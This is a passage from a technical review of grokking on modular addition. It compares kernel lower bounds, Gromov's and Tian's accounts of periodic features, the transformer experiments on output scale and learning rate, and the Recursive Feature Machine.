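| Score at frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Score at frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With a single frequency, the right answer scores highest, but the margin can be tiny. For p = 97 and frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbors score 0.998. Adding frequencies widens the margin because different wrong answers score well at different frequencies.

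### Gromov's weights

The algorithm needs products such as cos ωa · cos ωb, and a hidden unit can produce them by squaring. With one-hot inputs, a unit has one weight u(a) for each value of a and one weight v(b) for each value of b. If its activation function is the square, it outputs

(u(a) + v(b))² = u(a)² + v(b)² + 2u(a)v(b).

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave explicit weights for a network of such units. A unit with frequency k has

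u(a) = cos(ωa + φ₁), v(b) = cos(ωb + φ₂), and output weight cos(ωc + φ₃) for answer c.

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random, and φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. When multiplied out, the unit's contribution to the score of c is a sum of nine cosine waves. One of them is ½cos(ω(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃). Its phases sum to zero in every unit, so these waves add up across units. The other eight waves depend on combinations such as a − b + c or 2a − c and keep random phases, so they mostly cancel. With 1,000 units spread evenly over the frequencies, the right answer scores about 500, and the leftover waves shift each score by about 30. The right answer's score grows in proportion to the width, while the shifts grow only as the square root of the width, so the construction becomes more accurate in wider networks. It also works with ReLU units but needs more of them.

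Gromov trained networks of this form with mean-field scaling on about half of the addition table for p = 97. The networks grokked under plain gradient descent with squared error and no weight decay. Their trained weights were close to periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was concentrated near zero, more sharply with AdamW than with gradient descent. Trained networks also reached full accuracy at smaller widths than the hand-built one, because training can adjust the phases so that the unwanted waves cancel better than they do with random phases.

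In a footnote to *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) remark that gradient descent did not seem to find this solution in their experience. They give no measurements, and they used different initial weights and a small penalty on the largest weight, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

Gromov also measured how strongly the weights concentrated on a few frequencies. In a run with AdamW, this measure rose slowly from the first steps, rose much faster around grokking, and kept rising after test accuracy reached 100%. So the features were already moving toward the solution while test accuracy was still flat. Chou and colleagues found the same in other algorithmic tasks.

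The same construction solves many scrambled versions of the task. Renaming the values of a, the values of b and the answers only requires rearranging the weights to match. Gradient descent also works the same way whatever the names, which severely limits what a kernel can learn.

### Why a kernel needs a large share of the table

Mohamadi and colleagues started from this symmetry. Each value of a has its own weights, all initialized independently from the same distribution. Renaming the numbers in the training data therefore renames the predictions in the same way, apart from random differences in the initial weights. They call a learning method with this property permutation-equivariant, and proved that gradient descent and Adam both have it for the two-layer network. The method's average error on the true addition table therefore equals its average error over all renamed tables.

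As in the parity bound, a kernel machine trained on n examples can combine only n functions, which the kernel determines before any answers are used. The same n functions would therefore have to approximate the true table and all of its renamed versions. The renamed tables spread almost evenly over the space of possible functions, so n functions capture only a small part of a typical table. The parity bound showed only that a kernel fails on average over many possible targets. Here, because of the symmetry, failing on average over the renamed tables means failing on addition itself.

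The bound is simplest to state for a regression version of the task. The input is a triple (a, b, c), and the output should be p if a + b gives c and 0 otherwise, so there are p³ possible examples. For every permutation-equivariant kernel method,

(expected squared error) / (error of always predicting zero) ≥ 1 − 1/p − (n/p³) · exp(2/(p − 1)).

In the classification version, the network receives a pair and chooses among p answers. There are p² possible examples, and the bound uses n/p² instead of n/p³. At p = 113 the exponential is 1.02, so halving the error takes at least 48% of all examples, and removing 90% of it takes at least 88%. A table that stores the right answer for every training pair and returns zeros for the rest removes half the error with half of the examples. Under this bound, a kernel can therefore do at most slightly better than a table.

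The full network has the same symmetry and still generalizes, so symmetry alone does not prevent learning. The bound also requires a kernel chosen before training. It does not apply to kernels that treat some numbers as closer than others, such as one built from cosines and sines at suitable frequencies.

The initial NTK of a very wide network of this type depends only on which entries of the two inputs match. In the part that comes from the output weights, two triples with the same c have a similarity of 4 if a and b both differ, 4.8 if one of them matches and 9.6 if both match (for uniformly distributed initial weights, in suitable units). The triple (3, 4, 7) is therefore exactly as similar to (2, 5, 7), a correct sum, as to (6, 9, 7), an incorrect one.

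Like the parity bounds, these bounds apply to squared error and don't limit accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture a similar bound for accuracy but don't prove it. A small example suggests that this kernel's accuracy is below chance. Suppose p = 3 and the pair 0 + 0 = 0 is left out of training. In the remaining eight pairs, the answer 0 never occurs with a = 0 or with b = 0, while the answers 1 and 2 each occur once with a = 0 and once with b = 0. A least-squares fit that gives every answer a score for its a and a score for its b predicts −0.5 for the answer 0 and 0.75 for each of the others. The kernel makes the differences smaller but ranks the answers in the same order. In larger tables too, the right answer to a missing pair never occurs in the training data with that a or that b, so a kernel that gives more weight to training pairs with the same a or b tends to rank it low. This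 fits Gromov's description of grokking as a rise in test accuracy from 0%.

The kernel can still fit its training data. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that if the network is wide enough, kernel regression with its initial NTK can fit any set of answers exactly, even random ones. For 12,769 training triples at p = 113, their guarantee requires tens of thousands of hidden units. A network with fewer than 38 units has fewer weights than there are examples, so it cannot fit some sets of answers. A wide enough lazy network can therefore reach zero training error on modular addition while learning almost nothing about the rest of the table, as happens early in grokking.

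### How many examples a network needs

To show that other solutions generalize from less data, Mohamadi and colleagues looked at networks that fit the training data while keeping their largest weight small. They chose this measure because earlier theory links AdamW to solutions that limit the largest weight.

Such a solution has to exist for the argument to work, and they built one with eight units per frequency, or 904 units at p = 113. Instead of relying on random phases, they pair units with opposite signs, so that the unwanted terms cancel exactly:

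(cos ωa + cos ωb)² − (cos ωa − cos ωb)² = 4 cos ωa · cos ωb.

No weight in this network exceeds 1, for any p. They then proved that in the regression version, any sufficiently wide network that fits the training data with its largest weight close to the minimum generalizes once n is well above p², or a fraction 1/p of all triples. In the classification version, the right answer's score must exceed the others by a large margin relative to the largest weight, and the required n is about p^(5/3), or a fraction p^(−1/3) of all pairs.

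| At p = 113 | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| All possible examples | 1,442,897 triples | 12,769 pairs |
| Minimum for a kernel to halve the squared error | 696,000 (48%) | 6,160 (48%) |
| Scale at which small-weight networks generalize, without constants and logarithms | 12,769 (0.9%) | 2,640 (21%) |

The last row gives only rates of growth. The regression bound contains an extra factor of (log n)³, which is about 850 at n = 12,769, and the constant in its proof is in the millions. Even with a constant of 1, the bound would require more triples than exist unless p exceeded about 30,000. In classification, the error bound shrinks only as the square root of p^(5/3)/n, so guaranteeing 10% error would take 100 · p^(5/3) examples, which is fewer than the whole table contains only when p is above a million. The classification column also compares the kernel's squared error with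 the network's error rate.

The experiments are more convincing evidence of a gap. In the regression version with p = 47, the networks trained on about 11% of all triples and generalized. By the lower bound, a permutation-equivariant kernel with that much data has an error at least 86% as large as that of always predicting zero. The construction suggests that the largest weight need not grow with p, and it did not when training explicitly penalized it, but without the penalty a few weights did grow with p.

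### When the kernel changes

Mohamadi and colleagues also tracked how much the empirical NTK matrix differed from its initial value during training. In both versions of the task, the difference stayed negligible until the network had fitted its training data, then grew sharply, by orders of magnitude in regression. They saw the same pattern in a one-layer transformer, where the interpretation is more disputed.

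The measurements support a late exit from the lazy regime, but the measure also responds to changes in the kernel's size. This network's output is cubic in the weights and its NTK is of degree four, so doubling every weight multiplies the kernel by 16 without changing the relative similarities between inputs. The classification experiments used cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the correct answer's score rises further above the others, so training can keep increasing the weights long after training accuracy reaches 100%. The measure also doesn't divide the change in the kernel by the initial kernel's size, so a moderate early change could look negligible next to a very large late one.

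Shrinking the initial weights narrowed the gap between the training and test curves and eventually closed it. Mohamadi and colleagues explain that a network with very small weights has to grow them substantially before it can fit anything, and by then it has left the lazy regime. But the smaller weights also slowed training, and the networks took longer to generalize than before. The gap closed because they fitted their training data later, so its size alone doesn't show how quickly a network generalizes.

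### Tian's three stages

Mohamadi and colleagues compare the beginning and end of training. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) describes how the periodic features form in between and divides training into three stages.

**The output layer fits random features.** Let F be the matrix of hidden activations, with one row per training pair and one column per unit, V the output weights, and Y the correct answers. The gradient that reaches the hidden units is (Y − FV)Vᵀ, the remaining error times the output weights. If V starts random, this gradient is mostly noise at first, and the hidden units change little while the output layer fits the answers. This is a narrower kind of lazy training than the NTK describes, because only the output layer contributes to the fit.

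With weight decay λ, the output layer settles at the ridge regression solution, which leaves a small error. In a wide random layer, the activations for different training pairs are nearly uncorrelated once their averages are removed, so FFᵀ is roughly cN times the identity matrix, where N is the width and c a constant. Ridge regression then leaves a fraction λ/(cN + λ) of the answers unfitted, and the output weights are FᵀY/(cN + λ). Multiplying the two gives the gradient for the hidden units:

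λ/(cN + λ)² · YYᵀF.

A wider network leaves less error and needs smaller output weights, so for a fixed λ this gradient vanishes as N grows, and the hidden features stay random. (Tian's formula also vanishes with width, but it replaces one of the two cN + λ factors with a similar factor containing the number of examples. It also treats FᵀF as a multiple of the identity, which is impossible when there are more units than examples.) The gradient is proportional to λ when λ is small, which explains why weaker weight decay delays grokking.

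**Each unit performs gradient ascent on an energy function.** In the matrix YYᵀF, each unit's column depends only on that unit's own activations, so for a while the units learn independently. Tian shows that each unit performs gradient ascent on a function of its own weights, called the energy. For each answer c, let the total be the sum of the unit's activation over all training pairs with that answer. The energy is half the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. A unit has high energy if its activation differs systematically between answers. A linear unit has zero energy on the full table, because every value of a and every value of b occurs exactly once with each answer.

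For a quadratic unit with u(a) = A·cos(ωa + φ₁) and v(b) = B·cos(ωb + φ₂), the activations for answer c add up to a constant plus

pAB · cos(ωc + φ₁ + φ₂).

The energy of a single-frequency unit depends on the amplitudes A and B but not on the frequency or the phases. If the unit splits its squared weight evenly between two frequencies, its energy is half as high, and a slight imbalance between the two grows. Tian proved that for odd p, the only peaks of the energy are units with a single frequency. The output weights are proportional to FᵀY, so they take the form cos(ωc + φ₁ + φ₂), which is the phase condition in Gromov's construction.

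The formula above gives the same energy for all phases, so each peak is a ridge that includes Gromov's random phases. This contradicts the further claim in Tian's theorem that φ₁ and φ₂ add up to zero or half a turn at a peak. With that restriction, the hidden units could supply cos ω(a + b) but not sin ω(a + b), so the network could not distinguish a sum of 1 from a sum of −1.

**Units learn different features.** Once several units have similar activations, they can no longer be treated as learning independently. Tian shows that similar units then push each other apart. After the network has learned some of the frequencies, the energy function changes so that it peaks only at the missing ones. The units therefore cover different parts of the solution. With complex weights, 2p − 2 units are enough to reproduce the whole table. At p = 113 this is 224 units, compared with 12,769 if each unit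 memorized one pair.

Tian checked the sequence on networks with p = 71 and 2,048 hidden units, trained on 40% of the table. The output weights changed most at first and the hidden weights later. The proofs cover each stage separately and don't predict when one ends and the next begins.

The energy function also depends on which pairs are in the training set. According to Tian's theorem, a random sample on the order of p·log p pairs preserves the single-frequency peaks. At p = 113, this is about 530 pairs, or 4% of the table, if the constant factor is 1. In experiments with many values of p, the smallest training share that led to generalization fell at about the predicted rate as p increased.

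With fewer examples, the energy can have other peaks that correspond to memorized pairs. For p = 127 and 20% of the table, training with Adam produced periodic features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005, it produced features that did not generalize, although their energy was much higher. A network can therefore leave the lazy regime and change its features substantially, yet still memorize examples instead of learning the rule.

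### Starting the output weights at zero

Tian's analysis suggests that the lazy stage may not have to come first, although Tian writes that it does because the hidden units receive a useful gradient only after the output layer has fitted the answers. When the output weights start small, the gradient at an early time t is approximately t · YYᵀF plus noise from the initial output weights. The useful signal is therefore present almost immediately, and it fades when the output layer has fitted the data.

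If the noise is the problem, setting the output weights to zero at the start should help. Tian tested this with p = 41, 89 and 127, and the features formed sooner in each case. The benefit was larger in deeper networks, particularly with little data, where the number of passes through the data could fall from about 1,000 to 100.

This speedup is consistent with the slower training that Mohamadi and colleagues saw from small initial weights, because they shrank both layers. The activations of a quadratic unit are proportional to the square of its input weights, so making these weights ten times smaller makes the signal that trains the output layer a hundred times weaker. Tian's method keeps the activations at their normal size.

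### Grokking with and without weight decay

In Tian's experiments with p = 71, with results averaged over 15 runs, the networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero weight decay. The formula for the late gradient predicts this, since the gradient is zero when the weight decay λ is zero. Yet Kumar and colleagues had seen grokking on modular addition without weight decay, using plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100. A larger output scale α lengthened the delay and a small one removed it, as on their quadratic task. Their main example used p = 23, and they report the same behavior for most other values they tried, such as 13 and 31.

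| | Tian | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus p | 71 | 23 |
| Training pairs | 2,016 (40%) | about 476 (90%) |
| Hidden units | 2,048 | 100 |
| Loss | squared error | squared error |
| Result without weight decay | no grokking | grokking |

The ratio of hidden units to training pairs probably explains the difference. With 2,048 random features and 2,016 training pairs, the output layer alone can fit every pair exactly. The error then goes to zero, and so does the gradient for the hidden units. With 100 features and 476 pairs, the output layer generally cannot fit every pair exactly. Even the linearized version of the whole network has only 6,900 weights for about 10,900 output values. Some training error therefore remains as long as the features stay near their initial values, and this error keeps the hidden weights changing, much as it did on the quadratic task. Nobody has tested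 this explanation by varying only the width or the amount of data between the two setups.

Tian suggests instead that plain gradient descent takes longer than Adam to fit the output layer, so the hidden units accumulate more useful gradient in the meantime. Gromov's networks also grokked without weight decay, and for these Tian points to the large learning rate, which strengthens the early gradient. These explanations are compatible with the one based on width, since in all three the hidden units receive a useful signal before the training error vanishes. Tian concludes that weight decay is sufficient for feature learning but not necessary.

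Tian also cites Kumar and colleagues for the claim that a larger output scale α makes grokking faster, but they found the opposite. The learning rate may explain the confusion, because a larger α speeds up the initial training of the whole network unless one divides the learning rate by α², as Kumar and colleagues did.

We can't tell from the kernel bound whether fixed features would have failed in the run with p = 23, because the bound is negative when 90% of the table is training data. The evidence that this network began in the lazy regime comes from the effect of α on the delay.

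## Modular addition in transformers: is grokking a change of regime?

Power and colleagues discovered grokking in transformers. Most later experiments on transformers used AdamW and cross-entropy loss, but the theory of lazy training mainly describes gradient descent on squared error. This makes it harder to tell whether a transformer that groks is leaving the lazy regime.

A one-layer transformer receives a, b and an equals sign as three tokens and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each. Its attention layer adds information from the positions of a and b to the vector at the equals sign. A small two-layer network, the MLP, then processes this vector, and an output layer scores every possible answer. After grokking, these transformers add by rotation, as two-layer networks do.

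### The output-scale experiment

Kumar and colleagues took a transformer of this kind from work by Nanda and colleagues and multiplied its scores by α. The delay between fitting the training pairs and generalizing grew with α. At α = 0.15, the test loss fell almost at the same time as the training loss. The same had happened on their quadratic task, where α controls how lazy the network is. They concluded that laziness also controls grokking in transformers, despite the different architecture, loss and optimizer.

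Raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 had removed the delay at α = 0.5, but the delay returned when they then raised α to 1.4. In their view, a large α counteracts the change that weight decay forces on the kernel.

### The learning rate changes too

When Kumar and colleagues change α, they divide the learning rate by α² so that the output initially changes at the same speed. Singh and colleagues object that this rule suits plain gradient descent on squared error but not the transformer experiment.

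With cross-entropy, the error signal for each answer is its predicted probability, minus 1 if the answer is right. This lies between −1 and 1, so the gradient grows roughly in proportion to α, not α². Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the factor α cancels and each weight moves by about the learning rate per step. Dividing the learning rate by α² therefore makes the steps α² times smaller.

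The division also weakens weight decay. At each step, common implementations of AdamW multiply every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The table shows the effect for the settings Singh and colleagues used, η = 0.001 and λ = 1 at α = 1.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate under the 1/α² rule | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| Typical Adam step, relative to α = 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
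| Steps for weight decay alone to halve a weight | 173 | 693 | 2,772 |

Singh and colleagues then varied the learning rate and weight decay separately. Raising either one made the transformer generalize sooner. Under the 1/α² rule, a small α would therefore shorten the delay even if laziness played no part.

The same arithmetic weakens the weight-decay experiment. If Kumar and colleagues applied their rule there too, decay removed a fraction of each weight per step proportional to 4 in the first run, 20 in the second and 2.6 in the third. The delay vanished in the second run, when decay was fastest, and returned in the third, when it was slowest, as one would expect if weight decay alone controlled the delay.

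When Singh and colleagues used the 1/α² rule, they reproduced the original trend, but the size of the weight updates differed greatly between values of α. When they held the learning rate at 0.001, the updates were similar in size early in training, and the trend reversed, so larger values of α led to faster generalization.

They attribute the reversal to the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the softmax gives the first a probability of 73%. Multiplying both scores by 3 raises this to 95%, and dividing them by 3 lowers it to 58%. A larger α therefore makes the prediction more confident for the same scores, which is equivalent to lowering the softmax temperature. Temperature affects how quickly a network learns and how well it generalizes.

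A constant learning rate is not a clean test of laziness either. Singh and colleagues aimed for weight updates of equal size at every α, but in lazy training the weights are supposed to move less when α is large. The output should instead change at the same speed at every α. An Adam step of size η changes the output by an amount proportional to αη, so the learning rate should be divided by α, and the weight decay λ multiplied by α to keep ηλ the same. When α is large, the 1/α² rule makes the output change too slowly, and a constant learning rate makes it change too fast. Neither team reports the experiment with 1/α. The objection therefore removes the main evidence that laziness controls grokking in transformers, but the reversed trend does not show that laziness is irrelevant.

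### Do the features change during memorization?

Singh and colleagues also measured the features directly. They trained a transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the addition table. Using only the training pairs, they computed the effective rank of the activations at the equals sign, just before the output layer. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread, so it is ten if they vary equally in ten directions. It changed continuously throughout training, and they concluded that the transformer learns features from the start.

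This is evidence against a strictly lazy phase. The inner products of these activations form the part of the NTK that comes from the output weights. Rescaling all the activations would not change their effective rank, so a change in effective rank means that the kernel has changed in more than scale. Kumar and colleagues had themselves found that the loss of a grokking transformer soon departs from that of its linear approximation, and they attributed this departure to weight decay.

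All this is consistent with the lazy account's claim that the early network generalizes like a kernel machine. Its features might shrink, or adapt to individual training pairs, without encoding anything about addition. Its predictions for unseen pairs would then be as poor as the initial kernel's. The effective rank can't rule this out, because it measures how many directions the activations use, not whether those directions are useful for addition.

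A more decisive test would compute the empirical NTK when the transformer has just fitted its training pairs, and use it for kernel regression on those pairs. If this kernel does no better on unseen pairs than the initial one, the features that generalize must form later, as the lazy account requires. If it does much better, useful features formed during memorization, and the delay needs another explanation, such as the slow removal of a memorized component. Comparing the transformer's predictions for unseen pairs with those of its linear approximation at initialization would show whether it behaves like the initial kernel early in training.

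None of the three teams in the table below reports the kernel-regression test. Mohamadi and colleagues come closest, since they tracked the empirical NTK of a one-layer transformer. The kernel changed very little until the transformer had fitted its training set, then changed drastically.

| | Kumar and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Mohamadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW | gradient descent |
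| Penalty on weights | weight decay | weight decay of 1 | 10⁻²⁰ times the largest weight |
| Quantity tracked | loss, compared with the linear approximation | effective rank of the last activations | distance from the initial NTK |
| Before the training data are fitted | departs from the approximation early | changes continuously | changes very little |

These results need not conflict, because the optimizers differ. AdamW moves every weight by about the learning rate from the first step. In a layer of width 128, initial weights are typically about 0.09 (1/√128), so at a learning rate of 0.001, about 90 steps in the same direction can double a weight. Gradient descent with almost no penalty moves a weight only as far as needed to reduce the training error. A transformer may therefore grok under both optimizers but have a lazy phase only under gradient descent.

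As in two-layer networks, the NTK measurement could miss a moderate change during memorization. Mohamadi and colleagues also computed the kernel for only one of the p outputs.

### Step size and layer normalization

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* tests the link between feature change and grokking by intervening during training. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the addition table modulo 117. Almost all their networks fitted the training pairs within about a thousand steps. At a low learning rate, a network could then train for several hundred thousand more steps without generalizing. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 changed which hidden units were active on which inputs, and the network generalized, but raising it only to 0.001 had neither effect.

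The researchers attribute this to the effective learning rate, which for Adam is the learning rate divided by the size of the weights. Weight decay raises it by shrinking the weights. When they instead periodically rescaled the weights to roughly their initial size, networks with a high enough learning rate generalized quickly and consistently. As on the quadratic task, grokking did not require the weight norm to fall. The result also helps explain why Singh and colleagues could speed up generalization with either a higher learning rate or more weight decay.

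Changing the features was not always enough for the networks to generalize. When the researchers added layer normalization, which rescales a vector of activations to a standard mean and spread, the networks with rescaled weights failed to generalize at all. Layer normalization made the inputs to attention so large that attention concentrated on few positions, and the fixed weight norm prevented the network from correcting this. Applying weight decay to the adjustable scales inside layer normalization restored generalization.

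Singh and colleagues studied where in the transformer layer normalization has its effect. They averaged each setup over five runs and obtained this order, from fastest to slowest generalization:

- normalization before the MLP only
- normalization before both the MLP and attention
- normalization before attention only
- no normalization

All four setups ended with periodic embeddings, and how quickly they fitted the training data did not predict how soon they generalized. Three-layer transformers behaved similarly.

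To explain the order, Singh and colleagues measured the training loss of the transformer without normalization when every vector entering the MLP was rescaled to length 1. During memorization, this loss was much higher than the actual training loss, and it fell as the transformer began to generalize. The memorizing solution therefore relied on the lengths of these vectors, and normalization before the MLP prevents this.

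The effect of normalization inside attention depended on which inputs were normalized. Attention uses vectors called queries and keys to decide how much weight each position gets, and vectors called values to carry the information. Normalizing only the inputs to the values sped up grokking considerably. When only the inputs to the queries and keys were normalized, the transformer did not generalize within 10,000 passes through the data. Attention became too concentrated, which makes it hard to combine a and b, a step that addition by rotation requires.

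The length of the delay thus depends on which shortcuts the architecture allows. This does not show which of the two accounts of grokking is right, because layer normalization may also change how lazy a transformer is, and Singh and colleagues did not measure the NTK.

### Grokking with fixed features

Generalization can be delayed even when the features never change, as Musat's linear model of addition showed. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) studied a linear model that learns the weights of another linear model from N random examples with d input variables each. The examples vary less in some directions of the input space than in others. An error in the weights along such a direction has little effect on the training loss, so gradient descent corrects it slowly, but it has its full effect on the test loss. When r = d/N is below 1, the test loss late in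 training is about 1/(1 − √r)² times the training loss, a factor of 2.1 at r = 0.1 and 380 at r = 0.9.

Levi and colleagues count an output as correct if its squared error is below a threshold. With r = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.001, their formulas predict that training accuracy reaches 95% after about 2,400 steps and test accuracy does so after about 23,000. At step 2,400, test accuracy is only 17%, although the test loss has already fallen by 98%. Both losses keep falling smoothly, and nothing in the model changes when the test loss gets low enough for the outputs to count as correct. They therefore call this kind of grokking an artifact of the accuracy measure.

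*To Grok Grokking* proves the delay for the loss itself, so that delay is not an artifact of this kind. The model is a weighted sum of arbitrary fixed features, such as the output gradients of a linearized network, and is trained by gradient descent with weight decay. In the simplest case, the right answer is always zero. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features of equal size, 100 training examples and random initial weights. Fitting the examples corrects the weights in only 100 of the 1,000 directions, so about 90% of the initial test loss remains afterward.

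Only weight decay removes the rest. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001, the weights in the remaining directions shrink by one part in 100,000 per step, and the test loss takes about 230,000 steps to fall by a factor of 100. Halving the weight decay doubles this time. The theorem extends the result to any target that the features can express, under mild conditions on the features and with enough features and examples. A small enough weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long.

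This kind of delay can occur without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) presents a solvable model that groks without regularization, sudden spikes in the loss or rounding errors, all of which other researchers had proposed as explanations.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in Gaussian processes, which are kernel machines that also estimate how uncertain their predictions are. One task was to compute the parity of three bits hidden among 37 irrelevant inputs. Training minimized the error on the data plus a penalty for complexity. The model soon fitted the training data but generalized only later. Miller and colleagues attribute the delay to a slow move from a complex solution to a simpler one. When they removed the penalty, the model did not grok.

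Training also adjusted the kernel, so this is not a clear case of fixed features. One of the kernel's parameters, the length scale, determines how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. But this kernel can change far less than a neural network's. On a task with a sine wave, it had only two adjustable numbers. The model grokked there from one of three starting points, where it already fitted the data with an unnecessarily complex function.

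Miller and colleagues also produced grokking in linear regression, where the features were fixed. They trained the model on two examples, with one useful input, x, and three distracting ones: x², x³ and sin(100x). The initial weight was 0.0005 on x and 0.9 on each of the others. The model fitted the examples early, but its accuracy on new data caught up only after one to two thousand passes. Without weight decay, it did not grok. They needed these unusual starting weights to show the effect clearly, so the experiment establishes that grokking can happen in linear regression, but not that it is common.

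### What a grokking curve can prove

A grokking curve alone shows only that test performance improved later than training performance, by the chosen measure. A delay in the loss is more informative than one that depends on an accuracy threshold, because it means training was slow to correct some part of the solution that mattered more for new data than for the training examples. That part can be the features or the weights on features that never change.

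Inferring feature learning also requires evidence that the initial features could not have given the same final result from the same data. On modular addition, much of that evidence comes from the kernel lower bound. With 30% of the table at p = 113, a permutation-equivariant kernel has at least 69% of the squared error of always predicting zero. Mohamadi and colleagues note that the underlying symmetry also holds for transformers, with small modifications because both numbers share their embeddings. (Shared embeddings may let a kernel infer 5 + 3 from 3 + 5, which would weaken the bound.) A transformer that learns the whole table from 30% of it has therefore very probably changed its features, but only measurements made during training can show whether they changed before or after it memorized its examples.

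## Modular addition with most of the model frozen or without gradient descent

In ordinary training, gradient descent changes all of a network's weights at once, which makes it hard to tell which changes modular addition requires. Two experiments narrow this down, and the model learns modular addition in both. One replaces the network with a kernel machine that updates its own kernel without gradient descent. The other freezes a transformer's attention and MLP layers at their random initial weights, so training can change only how the network encodes the input numbers and reads out the answers.

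### A kernel machine that relearns its kernel

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, used an algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). It starts from a kernel with an adjustable matrix M, such as the quadratic kernel

K(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²,

with M set to the identity matrix. It then repeats this loop:

1. Solve kernel regression exactly, so that the predictor fits every training example.
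2. At each training input, compute how fast each output changes with each input variable. For every two input variables, multiply their rates of change, add up the products over the outputs and average over the training examples. The resulting matrix G is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP.
3. Replace M with the matrix square root of G.

These gradients are with respect to the inputs, and the predictor has no weights that gradient descent could adjust. Changing M has the same effect as multiplying every input by M^(1/2) before applying the original kernel, so the loop re-weights and mixes the input variables according to how much they affected the previous predictor.

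For example, the hidden quadratic function ½(β·x)² has gradient (β·x)β, so its AGOP is a multiple of ββᵀ, and a kernel with this M compares inputs only along β. A predictor that has only partly learned the function has an AGOP weighted toward ββᵀ, so the next round starts from a better kernel.

The inputs for modular addition are one-hot, so the initial quadratic kernel is 4 for two identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share a or share b, and 0 for all others. It treats all numbers alike, so the lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues applies to the first round. For p = 97, the RFM needs about a quarter of the table to learn addition. With that much data, the squared error of a kernel of this type on the remaining pairs is on average at least 98% of the error from always predicting zero. From the next round on, the kernel depends on the training answers, so the bound no longer applies.

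Mallinar and colleagues ran the loop for 30 rounds at p = 61. The regression fits the training data exactly, so the training loss was zero in every round. For about eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss hardly moved. The error on the correct answer's output alone stayed flat too, so averaging over 61 outputs was not hiding steady progress. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100%. Subtraction, multiplication and division gave the same pattern. This differs from grokking in Levi and colleagues' linear models, where the test loss falls smoothly throughout.

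### Why stripes in the matrix help

At p = 61, M is a 122 × 122 matrix made up of four square blocks. Two blocks compare a with a′ and b with b′, and they still treat all numbers alike. The other two compare the first number of one pair with the second number of the other. After training, these two blocks are circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The entry for a and b, written g(b − a), therefore depends only on b − a modulo p, and the matrix looks striped.

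If two pairs share neither a nor b, the quadratic kernel squares the following expression, plus a small constant:

g(b − a′) + g(b′ − a).

When the pairs have the same sum, b − a′ and b′ − a are equal. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 both give 2, and both differences are 1. For 5 + 4 and 3 + 5, which have different sums, the differences are 1 and 0. The square is larger on average when the two terms are equal. If the values of g are random numbers between 0 and 1, it averages 1.33 for pairs with the same sum and 1.17 for other pairs. The kernel therefore tends to treat pairs with the same sum as more similar, and regression can combine this small difference over many training pairs.

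For multiplication, the stripes appear only after reordering the numbers. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, and multiplying two of them adds their exponents. Because multiplication becomes addition, the blocks are circulant in this order. In the usual order, the blocks show no visible pattern, and Mallinar and colleagues warn that features for other tasks may be just as hard to recognize without the right mathematics.

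The learned matrices also have high rank. A single frequency of the rotation algorithm needs only four directions in the input space, a cosine and a sine for each of the two numbers, but both the RFM and trained networks used more. Feature learning on this task therefore differs from the hidden quadratic function, where it meant finding a few relevant directions.

Mallinar and colleagues proved that kernels with circulant blocks can carry out the rotation algorithm. Their proof assumes a separate hand-built matrix for each answer and training on the complete table. The resulting predictor matches the algorithm even on inputs that are not one-hot. Because the proof uses the complete table, it doesn't explain how the RFM finds the algorithm from only part of it. The update formula does not seem essential, because *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) uses a different one and also obtains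 grokking and circulant blocks at p = 61.

### Gradual features and sudden accuracy

Although the test loss was flat, the matrix was changing steadily. Mallinar and colleagues tracked this with two "hidden progress measures":

- Circulant deviation measures how much the entries vary along each stripe, relative to the overall size of the block. It is zero for an exactly circulant block.
- AGOP alignment is the cosine similarity between the current matrix and the final one.

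Both measures improved almost linearly during the first ten rounds. No one could have used either to predict the jump, because one requires knowing that the solution has stripes and the other requires the finished model.

Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a transition from lazy to feature-learning training can't be a general explanation of grokking. The RFM does show that a delay can occur without a long lazy phase, but it could not have had one, because its update rule changes the kernel in every round. Its first round also produces exactly the lazy solution, which fits the training pairs and fails on the others, and later rounds move away from it. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) suggest that future work make this correspondence precise.

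The comparison is also limited because the features of a network trained without weight decay stop changing when the training error reaches zero. The RFM algorithm requires its features to keep changing after that point. The experiment therefore shows what changing the features can accomplish, but not what causes them to change in a network.

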